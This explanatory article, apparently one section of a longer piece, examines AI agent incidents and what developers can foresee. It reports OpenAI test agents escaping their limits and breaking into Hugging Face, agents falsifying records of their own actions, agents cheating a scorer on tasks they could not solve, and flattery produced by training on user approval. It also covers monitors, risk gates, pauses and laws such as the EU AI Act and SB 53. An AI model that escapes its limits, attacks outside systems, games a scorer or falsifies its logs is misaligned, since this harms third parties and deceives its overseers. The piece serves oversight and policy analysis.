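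The message board's growth shows how hard it is to estimate *d* during an incident. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. If that means four hours, the number doubled about every 43 minutes. At that rate it would have reached 1,200 a little over three hours later, but it took up to five days, partly because growth depended on when OpenAI launched more batches of agents.

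METR and Redwood did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so most of the dates in the table come only from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long records of agents' actions and reasoning, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of some of its own actions, always on a small scale, so a monitor that trusted those records would have seen a slightly false account of what happened.

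OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is about ten days earlier than the alert that led to the discovery. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour, so a fairer test would be an incident their designers hadn't seen. OpenAI's other finding is more useful for prevention: when it reran the tests with the instructions and software it gives its customers, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

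An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These two steps can take an hour, during which harm that doubles daily would grow by about 3%, while harm that doubles every five minutes would grow to about 4,000 times its size. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. California alleges in its lawsuit that in the September case, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. No court has tested this claim.

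### How many incidents stay private

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. These cases were not necessarily successful attacks. If the figures are right, anyone who judged the danger from public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

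Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log every such case and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Aviation authorities do something similar with accidents and near misses, which is partly why few airliners crash from the same cause as an earlier crash.

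### Which of these effects were foreseeable

The flattery was a foreseeable kind of effect. OpenAI had discussed it, and researchers had published evidence that training on users' approval can encourage it. It was harder to foresee that this combination of changes would produce so much flattery.

Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable too, because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, a Turkish news report on the lawsuit). OpenAI now says that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

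The design of the test supports Bonta's view. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, an agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating. An agent with an impossible task could therefore gain by cheating and had nothing to lose. Someone could have worked that out from the scoring rules before running any tests.

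The details were much less predictable. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they expected a second check on how they had found it, which OpenAI's scorer did not make. An overseer who knew the real scoring rule would have had no reason to expect agents to spend days trying to satisfy an imaginary one. Even afterwards, investigators disagreed about the purpose of the attack. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked, while Hugging Face's investigators believed they were looking for solutions. One of the outside investigators, who studies such risks professionally, published a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

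By late June, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents outside the limits the company had set, which was enough to justify stopping the test. They didn't need to predict the victim or the week, which nobody could reasonably have done.

### Whether a correction will work

Correcting a system changes it, and the effects of that change can also be hard to foresee. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how much an organisation can learn from an agent's existing logs before it changes the agent. In their setting, a monitor gives each action a risk score, and a gate can stop the agent if the score is too high.

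Suppose an agent did harm during a logged run of four actions, which scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new gate that stops any action scoring above 0.94 would have ended this run at the third action. It would have prevented the harm if the harm came from the fourth action, but not if it came from the second. If the log records only that harm occurred, nobody can tell whether the gate would have prevented it. More logs of the same kind don't help, because they also omit when the harm occurred. In one experiment, omitting this time raised the highest level of harm consistent with the log by a factor of up to 2.5.

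A gate that refuses an action and lets the agent try again is harder to assess. The agent was never refused in the old log, so there is no record of what it would do next. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable. Zhao and colleagues then restarted only the runs that each gate would have interrupted, using saved copies of the agent's working environment. This led to the same decisions as a live trial and took about half as many calls to the agent.

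An organisation has to decide what to record before it knows what will go wrong. It can save the time of each action and regular copies of the environment without predicting a particular failure, though storing them costs money. The method also assumes that knowing about the gate doesn't change how the agent behaves. In one of the experiments, telling the agent about the gate made the predictions wrong.

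### What the law requires developers to foresee

The law has long used foreseeability to decide who must pay for harm. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of that kind and taken care to avoid it. Recent AI laws also use foreseeability.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models can pose systemic risks because of their reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce these risks.

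For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to identify "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after the product goes on sale. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. This oversight is meant to reduce risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The EU has delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

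Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents poorly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and fairly stable risks afterwards. Many agents, including most general coding assistants, also won't count as high-risk. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the Act's duties mostly fall on those who put models on the European market, so they may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for the July attack.

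California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most capable models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks. The damage reported from the Hugging Face attack was far below the threshold. A flaw in library A could cause more than $1 billion in damage, but recommending a sound library isn't one of the kinds of incident the law covers. Bonta's lawsuit relies on older law about public nuisance and unfair business practices.

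A duty that covers only foreseeable risks can discourage developers from looking for risks. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't predict how AI systems will behave, while the developers who could learn to predict it have the least incentive to try. If a developer counts its assistant's choices and finds the preference for library A, a court could then hold that the developer should have foreseen the danger, whereas one that never counted could say that nobody knew.

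Rane wants regulators to require tests that resemble real use, some of them run by independent parties, and to make developers publish the results. Under this proposal, courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and developers could rebut that presumption with evidence of thorough testing. Ignorance would become a weaker defence, and the law would treat more harms as foreseeable, but not those that even a careful developer would have missed.

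### Duties that don't depend on foresight

A duty to monitor applies whether or not anyone predicted the effect. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their use, and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. In the earlier example, where the harm doubles daily, it becomes irreversible after ten days. Reports made within 15 days can help other developers prevent similar incidents, but the developer involved has to stop the current one. Monitoring can detect only what someone has decided to record, so requiring makers of coding assistants to publish which libraries their assistants recommend would do more to address the library A problem than a general duty to watch for harm.

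Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. A developer that expects to pay for surprises has a reason to look for them and to hold back a model it doesn't understand. But the usual forms of strict liability still depend partly on what was foreseeable. The American Law Institute's widely used summary of tort law applies it only to uncommon activities with a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" that remains even when everyone is careful. The EU's new rules on defective products cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. In most cases, they let a maker avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

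Strict liability would also work poorly when harm spreads across many firms. In the library example, a flaw in A exposes 6,000 firms, of which about 1,000 use A because of the assistant. If nobody can tell which ones, each firm can show only a 17% chance that the assistant was responsible, and courts normally require more than 50%. A developer might also cause more damage than it could pay for, in which case the threat of a larger bill wouldn't affect its decisions.

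A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer before anything goes wrong. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests would have claimed that agents couldn't reach the internet or each other. The team that saw agents doing both in late May would have disproved that claim. If the company's rules had suspended any test whose safety case failed, the tests would have stopped without anyone having to imagine an attack on Hugging Face.

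The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and review it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14, an official review found that its safety case should have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record. AI developers would also have an incentive to treat a safety case as paperwork, especially if they chose their own reviewers.

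The simplest response to an effect that nobody understands is to pause, which responders can justify without knowing what is wrong. Suppose a needless pause costs $10,000 and letting a real incident continue costs $10 million. By expected cost, responders should pause whenever the chance that the incident is real exceeds one in a thousand. By similar reasoning, OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes stopping the default when staff aren't sure.

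Pausing a whole training programme is much more disruptive. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The September escape happened after the company had strengthened its security, so the pause had not given it enough time to fix the problem. Financiarul reports that OpenAI then cancelled the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, and suspended training of its most advanced systems. One company's pause doesn't bind its competitors, and OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

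A pause also stops only the harm that the model is still causing. If OpenAI had switched off the agents on 12 July, it would have stopped them from going further into Hugging Face's systems, but Hugging Face would still have had to replace the credentials the agents had already taken.
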